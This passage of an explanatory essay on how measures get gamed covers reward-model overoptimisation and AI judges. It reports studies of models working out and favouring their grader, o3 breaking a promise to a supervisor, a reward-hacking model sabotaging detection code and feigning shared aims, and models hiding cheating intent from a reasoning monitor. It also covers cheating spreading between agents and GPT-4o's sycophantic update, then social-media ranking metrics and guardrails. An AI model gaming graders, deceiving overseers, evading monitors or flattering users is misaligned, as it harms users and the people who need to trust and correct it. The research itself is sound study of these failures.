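The gain is limited by the amount of data or by how far training may change the system, whichever limit is reached first. A developer with little data should therefore stop training sooner. Extra data also help less and less. If the gain were exactly proportional to the square root of log C, where C is the number of comparisons, a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion to double the gain, because log C would have to be four times as large.

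They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve explained 99 per cent of the variation in peak gold score, while a straight line explained 57 per cent. A logarithm fitted almost as well as the square root of a logarithm, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for this particular formula. In both studies the gold model is a stand-in for people, and Aouad and colleagues list human preferences among the things left to test.

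Gui and colleagues rarely saw downturns in their tests, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the curve, because 32 answers per question may be too few to reach the peak.

Developers now also use language models to judge longer tasks, where a fluent report can hide a failure. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, studied a small model that judged customer-service agents. With general instructions, its rate of wrongly passing failed work was 17.3 per cent. Instructions developed from examples with known outcomes cut the rate to 11.5 per cent, but the difference was only three cases.

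A weakness in a judge matters more once a model is trained against that judge. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They rewarded one version for how concerning its findings were and another for identifying a behaviour they had planted. Both rewards failed because the auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions they had not established. Asking a judge to compare two investigations of the same model worked better. The researchers also had to include models with nothing to find, so that false alarms would count against the auditor.

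### Models that work out what the grader wants

Reward hacking is when an AI system games the score used to train or grade it. A model can do this out of a fixed habit. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, use "reward-seeking" for something broader, in which a model forms beliefs about its grader and changes its behaviour to suit those beliefs. A reward-seeker may behave well as long as its grader rewards good behaviour. More training on the same grader can't remove the tendency, because a reward-seeker gets the same marks as a model that really does what its developers intend.

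To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader preferred a certain coding style and that users preferred the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. Neither style was better than the other, so a model had little reason to choose one except to please somebody. The measure of reward-seeking was:

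Gap = (use of the style when the grader prefers it) − (use of it when the users prefer it)

A positive gap means the model favours the grader over the users. The documents had to cover both parties because a model that learned only the grader's preferences might treat them as the users' preferences too. The researchers also avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt, since capable models sometimes detect that this is a test and choose the answer they predict the evaluators will like.

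They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew as training went on, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. When the documents set two of these other parties against each other, the gap changed much less. Training apparently made the model more responsive to graders in particular, rather than to authority in general.

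Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

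In each case, according to the documents, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader would reward. The late version sometimes acknowledged this conflict in its written reasoning before choosing what the grader would reward. A test in which the model could falsify reports gave a similar result.

The evidence has some weak points. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets of coding tasks and mixed on the other two. When the researchers tested the method on a model they had trained to please users, results on three of the four sets wrongly suggested a slight preference for the grader. The researchers attribute this to the model's imperfect training. If the method is biased towards the grader, the size of any single gap is doubtful, but a constant bias could not explain why the gap grew. The o3 versions were also never released, and safety training might have changed the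 result.

Models that had learned to reward-hack also showed larger gaps. On one coding style, the average gap was 33 percentage points for the open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 for a version of it trained to reward-hack. For Kimi K2.5, the figures were 2 and 15. Reward hacking seems to go with a broader tendency to respond to graders, though how strongly depends on the model.

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the o3 finding on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This was one person's project on a training course, and Olmo 3 may have had too little reinforcement learning for the effect to emerge. But o3's training run is private, so outsiders can't repeat the original experiment, and a failure on a model that anyone can examine deserves some weight.

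### When should reward-seeking spread?

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis from a toy model.

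Suppose, to use invented numbers, that training lasts 20 rounds. A narrow shortcut starts at odds of 1 to 100 against honest work, and its odds triple in each round that uses the one kind of task it suits. A general strategy of working out what the grader checks starts at odds of 1 to 10,000, but its odds double in every round, whatever the task.

If all 20 rounds use the same kind of task, the narrow shortcut wins easily. If they cover ten kinds of task, a shortcut suited to one of them is reinforced in only two rounds and finishes at odds of about 1 to 11, while the general strategy is reinforced in all 20 and finishes at about 100 to 1. *Physics of RL* also found that enough variety could make up for a strategy's being very rare at the start.

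This is a problem for developers, who usually correct narrow habits by varying the training. Moving the coin around, for example, would teach the game-playing agent to stop running to the right. According to these models, the same variety could encourage a habit of studying the grader. The o3 results fit this prediction but don't test it, because they come from a single run and nobody varied the mix of tasks while holding everything else constant.

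### When cheating on tests leads to other misbehaviour

In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether a model that learns to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaves in other ways. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks whose graders it could fool. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to cooperate with malicious users and to pretend to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time.

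The wider misbehaviour did not appear when the researchers prevented the cheating. Safety training based on ordinary chats made the model behave well in chats but not when it worked as an agent, while more varied safety training worked better. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it cheated on nearly every task, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The score rewarded the same actions with or without this permission, so the wider misbehaviour seems to have come from learning to do something that the model had reason to think was wrong.

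The researchers supplied the information about cheating, so the experiment shows what can happen but doesn't measure how often it happens in ordinary training. Højmark and colleagues also note that this remedy is partial and can still have unwanted effects in new situations.

Punishing a model for admitting that it cheats is a less promising remedy. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, describes a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor could detect cheating on coding tasks by reading a model's written reasoning. When the researchers made the monitor part of the training reward, models under strong optimisation kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intent. Counting cheats in the written reasoning would therefore have overstated the improvement. In another experiment that Vaid cites, models learned to hide their cheating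 even though the penalty applied only to their final actions.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

All of these studies look at models one at a time, but companies increasingly run teams of AI agents that read each other's work. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to see whether cheating spreads in such teams. The agents wrote programs to pass a set of tests, including a faulty one that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past the faulty test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

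When agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7 per cent of them cheated. The rate was 94 per cent among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record, and 4 per cent among those that saw only honest work. With another OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-terra, a single accepted cheat raised the rate from 17 to 58 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that the ranking of the models may depend on the task, because in another study a different Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI one.

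Telling agents during a task that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests raised cheating from 4 to 30 out of 68, with no teammate's work in view. Vaid suggests that the agents treated "accepted" as permission. In the Anthropic experiment, by contrast, permission to cheat during training seemed to make the habit less harmful elsewhere.

Permission can't be the whole explanation, because agents still copied cheats that had been rejected. An AI reviewer turned down all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated. The next agent can still learn a method from a rejected cheat, and the honest agents in these experiments had no way to pass the faulty test. Leaving the code of rejected work out of the record might be safer, though Vaid did not test this.

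Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, especially early on. After the same warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the record did not mark the cheat as accepted, and 82 per cent cheated if it did.

In networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six others' work, one planted cheater was enough to make cheating spread. The share of agents cheating rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, while the others did so 2 per cent of the time. Yet when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

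Other experiments suggest that the habit of cheating lasts mainly within a conversation. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70 per cent of the time, against 32 per cent for those that started with an empty record. Fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes cheated 39 per cent of the time. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, so the results provide little evidence of how often such cheating begins in ordinary work.

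### How AI systems compare with people

Vaid points out that people, too, are more likely to break a rule when they see others break it with approval. The resemblance is perhaps unsurprising, since language models learn from human writing and developers then train them to produce work that people like. A target can also lead both people and models to neglect work that isn't measured. The salesperson stopped helping customers because only selling earned a bonus, and the model in the invented coding example, rewarded only for passing the tests, stopped solving tasks.

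People and AI systems can come to exploit a score in very different ways. A salesperson offered a bonus may have other reasons to help customers, such as satisfaction in the work, and the bonus has to outweigh them. Each round of training changes the model itself, so training can remove both its tendency to do honest work and its chance to learn from that work. The change can also be quick. A company may need months to learn how its staff respond to a target, while a training run can include millions of attempts, and even a rare trick will turn up in some of them.

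Scale also matters after training, because every copy of a trained model has the same tendencies. A fault that the developers miss will be present wherever the model is used. By contrast, when Bristol Eye Hospital met its target by cancelling follow-up appointments, other hospitals did not automatically do the same. However, developers can correct every copy at once by replacing the model, while a health service cannot replace all its managers at once.

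Awareness of the rule varies more among AI systems than among people. The coin-game agent had no concept of a rule. Vaid's agents had the rule in their instructions, and the late version of o3 sometimes wrote down the conflict between its grader and its developers before choosing to satisfy the grader. A model may also take its grader into account without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of this in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

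Researchers can run experiments on AI systems that they can't run on people. They can give the same model the same task hundreds of times and change a single line of its instructions, or make two copies that differ only in what they were taught about the grader. Nobody could have rerun the month at the medical-device company with a different target and the same employees, because the employees would have remembered the first attempt.

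## What happens when users and an AI system adapt to each other through one measure?

At the medical-device company, people adapted to a target that stayed the same for months, and in the o3 experiments a model adapted to its grader. With a social media feed or a chatbot, the users and the system adapt to each other at the same time. The feed learns from what people click on and changes what it shows them, which changes their next clicks and therefore the next training data. People who write for the feed also notice what does well and produce more of it. All these changes respond to one measure, such as clicks or comments, so a fault in it can spread through users, writers and software together.

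### Predictions that help to make themselves true

Suppose a video site has two equally good cooking videos, A and B. 40 per cent of visitors watch whichever one is at the top of the page, and 20 per cent watch the one below. The site predicts 40 per cent for A and 20 per cent for B, so it puts A on top, and the results match the predictions exactly. If it had predicted the reverse, it would have put B on top and been right again, so its accuracy is no evidence that A is the better video.

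Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In their example, a bank decides that an applicant is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They judge such a model by its performative risk:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

θ is the model's settings, Z is the data, and ℓ is the loss, a penalty for errors. D(θ) is the distribution of data that appears once the model is in use. Ordinary machine learning treats the data as fixed, but in this formula θ appears twice because changing the model changes both its predictions and the behaviour it has to predict.

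Developers usually deal with changing data by retraining. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it helped to produce yields the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the two can differ. The table adapts their example, with invented figures, to a viewer deciding whether to watch a political video. The viewer's chance of watching is 60 per cent when the site predicts 50 per cent, and it rises by a quarter of a percentage point for each point added to the prediction.

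| Model | Predicted chance of watching | Actual chance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 60% | 62.5% | 0.2350 |
| Stable, after repeated retraining | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0.2322 |
| Optimal | 70% | 65% | 0.2300 |

The stable model is exactly right about behaviour it partly caused. The optimal model is off by five points, yet it has the lowest error. Its exaggerated prediction makes the viewer more likely to watch, and behaviour closer to certainty is easier to predict. A system that minimises this loss can therefore lower it by making people more predictable. Neither model contains information about whether the viewer was glad to have watched, so a low performative risk is a good sign for V only if the loss measures V.

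Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a stable model if the loss has a suitable shape and behaviour does not respond too strongly to small changes in the model. The example of the two cooking videos breaks the second condition, because a tiny change in the predictions can swap their places. If the loss also meets a further condition, stable and optimal models are close together. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that a stable model can be far from optimal without such conditions.

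The theory also assumes that the same model produces the same behaviour whenever someone deploys it. This is doubtful for a feed whose users and publishers keep learning, and Facebook's experience in 2018 suggests that the publishers' learning can matter a lot.

### What Facebook counted as meaningful

Mosseri (2018) announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that Facebook would predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends and show those posts higher in the News Feed. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said that interacting with people was better for wellbeing than passively watching videos, and that he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) describe a second motive in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal report on leaked documents. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen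 through 2017, and the company feared that people might eventually leave.

The intended outcome, V, was closer relationships and better wellbeing. The metric, M, was "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, a points total. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report on the same leak, gives the weights for the first half of 2018. (Hagey and Horwitz give different figures for event invitations.)

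| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare with no added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it had at least five different tokens. Facebook could also multiply the points by 0.5 if the people involved only shared a group, and by 0.3 if they were strangers. The formula did not distinguish quarrels from other conversations, so a short insult from a friend was worth as much as 30 likes, and the same insult from a stranger was worth nine.

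Facebook worked out the weights in little over a month. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also studied experiments in which some posts got extra likes or comments, to estimate how much more people would post as a result. The second method measures what keeps people posting, so it fits the worry about falling engagement better than the aim of wellbeing. Many people in the survey put a low value on having their posts reshared, but Facebook gave even a reshare with no added text five times the weight of a like.

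Van der Maden and colleagues object that Facebook replaced the success metric of a huge platform all at once instead of making small changes. They also complain that developers decided what "meaningful" meant without consulting users. They inferred this from the Journal's report, and the survey of 69,000 people shows that the claim is too strong. But the survey covered types of feedback and relationships, and Jenna Burrell of the research organisation Data & Society told CNN that she saw no sign in the document of questions about what people posted or wrote in comments. Facebook surveyed users again that summer, and many felt that their feeds had got worse, but by then acting on the answers may have been harder than getting them.

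### How publishers and political parties responded

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. A BuzzFeed list about white people had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while its posts on animals and self-care did poorly. He wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed was losing traffic and so had a motive to complain, but a Facebook researcher then found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments, and that the same was true of 13 other popular publishers and sites.

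Political parties gave similar accounts. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the negative share of its posts from half to 80 per cent. Parties in Spain told Facebook that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Some European parties said they had changed their policies to suit the platform. This evidence is limited because it consists of what parties told Facebook, and a party that runs a nasty campaign may prefer to blame an algorithm. Still, the weights gave all of them a good reason to provoke comments.

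Tests on users would have missed much of this. Cunningham and colleagues describe a 2018 Facebook survey of 100,000 people that found no difference in general wellbeing between those who had the MSI ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months. In another test, the new ranking increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5 per cent. But both groups were reading posts by the same publishers and parties. If those posts became angrier, both groups saw them, so comparing the groups would not reveal the change.

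By the company's own measures, the change mostly succeeded. It slowed the fall in comments and generally increased the number of people using Facebook each day, though it reduced daily use on Android phones in India. That made the metric hard to give up. In 2020 an internal team proposed removing a boost for posts that the software predicted would spread through long chains of reshares, as Facebook had already done for political and health posts. According to the team leader's memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing a wider change but said "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." The company was using MSI to decide whether to correct a fault in MSI, which is single-loop learning when double-loop learning was needed.

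Facebook at first gave the "angry" emoji the same five points as other reactions, then cut it to 1.5 and later to zero. Nieman Lab (2021), summarising a Washington Post investigation, reports that people then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and were as active on Facebook as before. Another remedy failed because, as with heavy-tailed errors, a few values were extreme. Facebook could halve the score of a post its software judged bad, but a few posts had scores as high as a billion, and half a billion was still enough to reach the top of a feed.

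Facebook's vice-president of engineering, Lars Backstrom, told the Journal that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that a team at the company worked to reduce the damage. A spokesman said that partisan divisions had grown for decades before Facebook existed. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021) accused the newspaper of quoting selectively and denied that the company systematically ignored inconvenient research. He was right that the leak shows only part of the company's thinking, but he did not discuss the weights.

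### Would people choose what the ranking chooses?

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) used Twitter to test whether an algorithm that shows people angry posts is just giving them what they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected two sets of posts for each: the first ten that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown them, and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. Comparing the two sets separates the effect of the ranking from people's choices about whom to follow. Participants then rated all the posts in random order, without being told which set each came from.

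The table gives the differences in standard deviations so that results for different questions can be compared. A positive figure means the engagement-based set had more of what the question measured.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all posts | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political posts | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
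| Reader wants to see posts like this, all posts | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see posts like this, political posts | −0.18 |

People slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, so engagement was some guide to what they valued. But they preferred political posts from accounts they followed to the political posts the algorithm chose. Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that the engagement-based ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so the mismatch between time spent and stated preference was clearest for political posts.

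Milli and colleagues then re-sorted the roughly 20 posts in each person's feed by whether the person wanted to see more like them. The new feed was less angry and hostile, but mainly because it had fewer posts from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated posts by choosing the less hostile one, hostility fell a good deal without this bias towards the reader's own side. Asking people what they want therefore improves the measure in some ways, but also brings in their preference for hearing from people who agree with them.

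The study covered only one moment, and people who felt worse about their opponents just after reading a post may not have kept feeling that way. Its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they rated 20 posts in a survey, which is unlike scrolling. The comparison feed also isn't wholly independent of the algorithm, because people often follow accounts the algorithm has shown them.

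### The case for engagement

Every visit produces engagement data such as clicks, pauses and replies, while surveys reach only a small fraction of users. Cunningham and colleagues report from their workshop that on most platforms only a few per cent of users use any ranking control apart from following accounts. When one platform trained a model to predict people's survey answers, the predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the real answers. It would be hard to rank billions of posts using only a signal that scarce and noisy.

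People also use feeds more when engagement helps to rank them. In 2020 Facebook and Instagram gave some users feeds in roughly chronological order. Over the next three months, time spent fell by 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram. An internal Facebook presentation from 2018, quoted by Gizmodo, called the evidence in favour of ranking "extensive, and nearly universal". Using time spent to justify ranking by engagement is partly circular, since time spent is itself a form of engagement. The same presentation also said that ranking discouraged personal sharing. But the chronological feed increased the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70 per cent on Facebook, where the usual ranking also took account of quality.

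Publishers can exploit an engagement measure by provoking real comments. A third argument, that engagement is hard to fake at scale because thousands of fake comments require thousands of convincing accounts, is true but doesn't address this. In 2019 Facebook found that people in Kosovo and Macedonia were running many of its most popular pages and groups for Americans of a particular identity, mainly by copying posts that had already done well. Surveys are harder to exploit this way because the platform randomly picks who answers.

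Cunningham and colleagues report that engagement requiring more effort or intent, such as saving a post or writing a longer comment, tends to better predict whether people keep using a service. Given this, Facebook's choice to award 30 points for a comment may have been more reasonable than it looks in hindsight. In 2012 YouTube stopped ranking videos by clicks alone and began to also count the time people spent watching. Clicks fell at first, but more people kept coming back in the long run.

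Platforms have also had some success combining engagement with other signals. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether people were likely to call them "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent. Another Facebook model learned from clicks on the X that dismisses a post. It raised "worth your time" ratings by 3.3 per cent and cut viral inflammatory content by 8 to 10 per cent. Several platforms have found that posts are often better when people who usually disagree with each other engage with them.

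These signals have weaknesses too. Survey answers depend on the wording, and people may say that a post would anger others but not that it angers them. Some users report or dismiss posts to suppress views they dislike. Platforms can also choose their questions strategically. Former employees have said that Facebook asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation.

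The evidence supports giving engagement less weight where it disagrees most with what people say they value. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts. Two other platforms at the workshop also rank political and health posts differently from other posts. Varying the weight by topic seems better than treating engagement as a good or bad measure everywhere, since a comment under a recipe probably means something different from a comment under an attack on a politician.

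### What happened when researchers changed the feed

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest independent test of other objectives. A browser extension changed what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X (formerly Twitter) for up to six months around the 2024 American election. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 participants to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives. Two alternatives promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of them also demoted insults and outrage. The third added posts that challenged political stereotypes, the fourth favoured posts likely to interest both parties, and the fifth added reliable news.

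The main aim was to reduce affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Across all five feeds, the gap shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers estimated that this equals about two and a half years of the long-term rise in the United States. On their combined index, the effect was 0.027 standard deviations, which is very small.

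| Outcome | Average effect of the five feeds |
|---|---|
| Affective polarization | Small fall |
| Time on Facebook | 22 seconds a day less |
| Time on Reddit | 12 seconds a day less |
| Time on X | 19 seconds a day more |
| Users' reported experience of the platforms | Slightly worse |
| Wellbeing, news knowledge, empathy for the other side, support for partisan violence | No significant effect |

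The result for polarization passed the usual test of significance, which a treatment with no effect would pass one time in 20. But the team had ten main outcomes. If none had changed and all were independent, at least one would pass about 40 per cent of the time. Chance is a less likely explanation here because all five feeds moved polarization in the same direction, and because in 2025 Piccardi and colleagues found that polarization fell by 2.1 points after ten days of demoting hostile political posts on X.

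The feed that added news had one of the clearest effects on polarization, but it did not detectably improve people's knowledge of the news, as intended, and it made their experience worse. The feed that promoted constructive posts and demoted hostile ones also reduced polarization, without significantly worsening people's experience. The increase in time on X suggests that a platform's ranking may not be the best available even for engagement.

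Other changes have had no detectable effect on polarization. Stray and colleagues list experiments on Facebook and Instagram that limited reshares, demoted sources the user agreed with or restored chronological feeds. In 2026 Gauthier and colleagues reported that switching people between the algorithmic and chronological feeds on X did not change polarization either. Reducing engagement-based ranking is therefore not enough to make people less hostile, at least over the length of these studies, and what replaces it may matter more.

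These experiments all changed the feed for some users while most publishers carried on as before. Stray and colleagues expect a larger benefit if a whole platform adopted such a ranking, because writers would have a reason to be more constructive. That is plausible, but Facebook also expected its 2018 change to encourage better conversations. If a classifier rewarded signs of compassion, some publishers would learn to produce those signs with as little effort as possible.

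### When ChatGPT became too agreeable

Chatbots have a shorter feedback loop because they write the content themselves. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thought had gone wrong.

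OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down often identifies a real failure, but people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and training on their approval makes such answers more common. OpenAI believed that the new signal, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

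This was an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and more recent data, and OpenAI thought each change might have contributed. It did not publish an experiment that removed the thumbs-up data alone. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understood all the ways it could go wrong.

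The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, none of which measured sycophancy, and the users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI trusted the test results over their impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear from early use. The company changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

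*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation carried by Khaleej Times, cites four employees who said that users preferred the version that won the A/B tests, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. But The Decoder's summary of the same investigation says that the team responsible for the model's tone had found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. The accounts differ on how clear the warning was, but they agree that people who talked to the model noticed a problem that the measurements had not captured.

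OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and promising to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results are good. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), the company said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came to do. It also said it had changed how it used feedback and was working on measures of long-term usefulness, but gave no details of either. ChatGPT also began suggesting breaks during long conversations.

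OpenAI still pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits are a better sign of this than time spent, because a good answer may take only a minute to read. But a visit for flattery counts the same as a visit for sound advice. According to the employees, the version that OpenAI had to withdraw in April had done well on this measure.

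## How can a system be built so that a wrong measure is noticed and corrected?

OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o even though some expert testers had doubts. A system therefore needs people who can notice a bad measure and have the power to act on it. Designers can also choose measures that are harder to break. This takes care, because even an obvious fix can fail, as one does in the maths game Battleship Numberline.

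### Repairing the maths game's metric

Lomas and colleagues suggest combining accuracy with the amount of play. Whether this would have helped depends on what "accuracy" means. If it means hitting the target, the combination makes the problem worse, because a bigger target turns poor estimates into hits.

The table compares three designs, using invented figures. In the fixed test, every child places the same numbers on the line before and after playing, and the software records only how far off each answer is.

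| Target (share of the line) | Estimates per child | Hit rate | Hits per child | Average error in play | Fall in error on the fixed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (10%) | 20 | 35% | 7 | 11 points | 4 points |
| Medium (20%) | 25 | 64% | 16 | 10 points | 6 points |
| Huge (40%) | 40 | 80% | 32 | 12 points | 2 points |

The huge submarine gets twice as much play as the small one. Multiplying play by the hit rate gives the number of hits, and by that measure the huge submarine leads by more than four to one. An algorithm using this supposedly improved metric would choose the huge submarine even more readily.

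Estimation error is a better measure of accuracy because it doesn't depend on the size of the target. The medium target wins on that measure alone. But if the team multiplied play by 100 minus the error, the huge target would win again, by 3,520 to 2,250, because the designs differ far more in play than in error. The real game might well have had this problem, since children with larger targets estimated about as accurately as the others in one of the 2013 experiments.

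The fall in error on the fixed test is the measure closest to what the designers wanted, and by that measure the medium target does best. The designers can then require a minimum amount of play, such as 15 estimates per child, instead of maximising it.

This metric still misses children who leave before the final test. The team could put the second set of fixed questions partway through the game and count anyone who leaves before it as having learned nothing. If half of the medium-target players and 80 per cent of the huge-target players got that far, the average gains would be 3.0 and 1.6 points, so the medium target would still score higher. The rule underrates designs that teach quickly but lose players, but it stops a design from scoring well because only keen children stayed.

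A design could also raise its apparent gain by confusing children during the first test, so children should take that test before the software assigns them a design. The metric still doesn't measure whether the submarine looks ridiculous, so a person has to look at it.

### Several metrics and guardrails

Adding metrics can protect things that a single metric leaves out. *Building less-flawed metrics* argues that if a school is judged on reading and arithmetic, even a rough measure of the other subjects, such as hours of art, removes some of the pressure to cut them. But extra metrics don't help if the same trick raises them all. Testing more subjects, for example, won't stop pupils from cheating, and it uses up more lesson time.

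InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021) describes the guardrails Airbnb uses to check its A/B tests for harm to metrics that other teams care about. One check flags a test if a metric falls by more than a set threshold. Another requires the test to have enough data, for example enough to bring the standard error below 0.8 times that threshold. A third flags any statistically significant fall, however small, in especially sensitive metrics such as revenue. The system flagged about 25 tests a month, and the company stopped about five of them after human review.

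Rydberg (2026), in *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*, reports a much higher rate of intervention than Airbnb's, but the figure is harder to interpret. Rydberg first attributes the 42 per cent to guardrails that detected harm, then says it includes changes that merely failed to improve their target, so it doesn't show how much harm the guardrails prevented. Spotify also sells the testing software that the post promotes.

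Adding guardrails means that a test needs more users and takes longer. If a harmless change has an 80 per cent chance of passing each of five independent guardrails, it has only a 33 per cent chance of passing them all. Raising that to 80 per cent requires a pass rate of about 96 per cent on each guardrail, which takes roughly 80 per cent more users. Halving the size of the fall that a guardrail must detect takes four times as many users.

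Automatic checks produce false alarms. Spotify's *What is an Auto-Rollback?* calculates that testing ten metrics at the 5 per cent level will give about one false alarm in every two launches. It suggests having a person review alarms at that level and stopping a launch automatically only at the 1 per cent level, which would cut false stops to about one in ten launches.

Guardrails can miss small losses that add up. If a guardrail allows each change to lower a measure by up to 0.5 per cent, a team could launch 20 changes that each lower it by 0.2 per cent and lose about 4 per cent overall. A long-running experiment that withholds all 20 changes from some users could reveal the total loss. A more serious limit is that a team can only set guardrails for harms it has thought of.

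### Settling for good enough

Another remedy is to set a level that is good enough and not push beyond it. An earlier draft of *Building less-flawed metrics* gives the example of salespeople who earn a bonus for reaching a target. They have less reason to steal credit from colleagues or pester customers than those who gain from every extra sale. The Chinese medical-device company halved its AI quota, which left a target in place but made it less harmful.

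*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) proposes applying the same idea to language models, with a method that maximises one reward when choosing an answer and requires the others only to reach set thresholds. Developers then don't have to decide how much of one good is worth trading for another, but the method doesn't protect them if the maximised reward is faulty.

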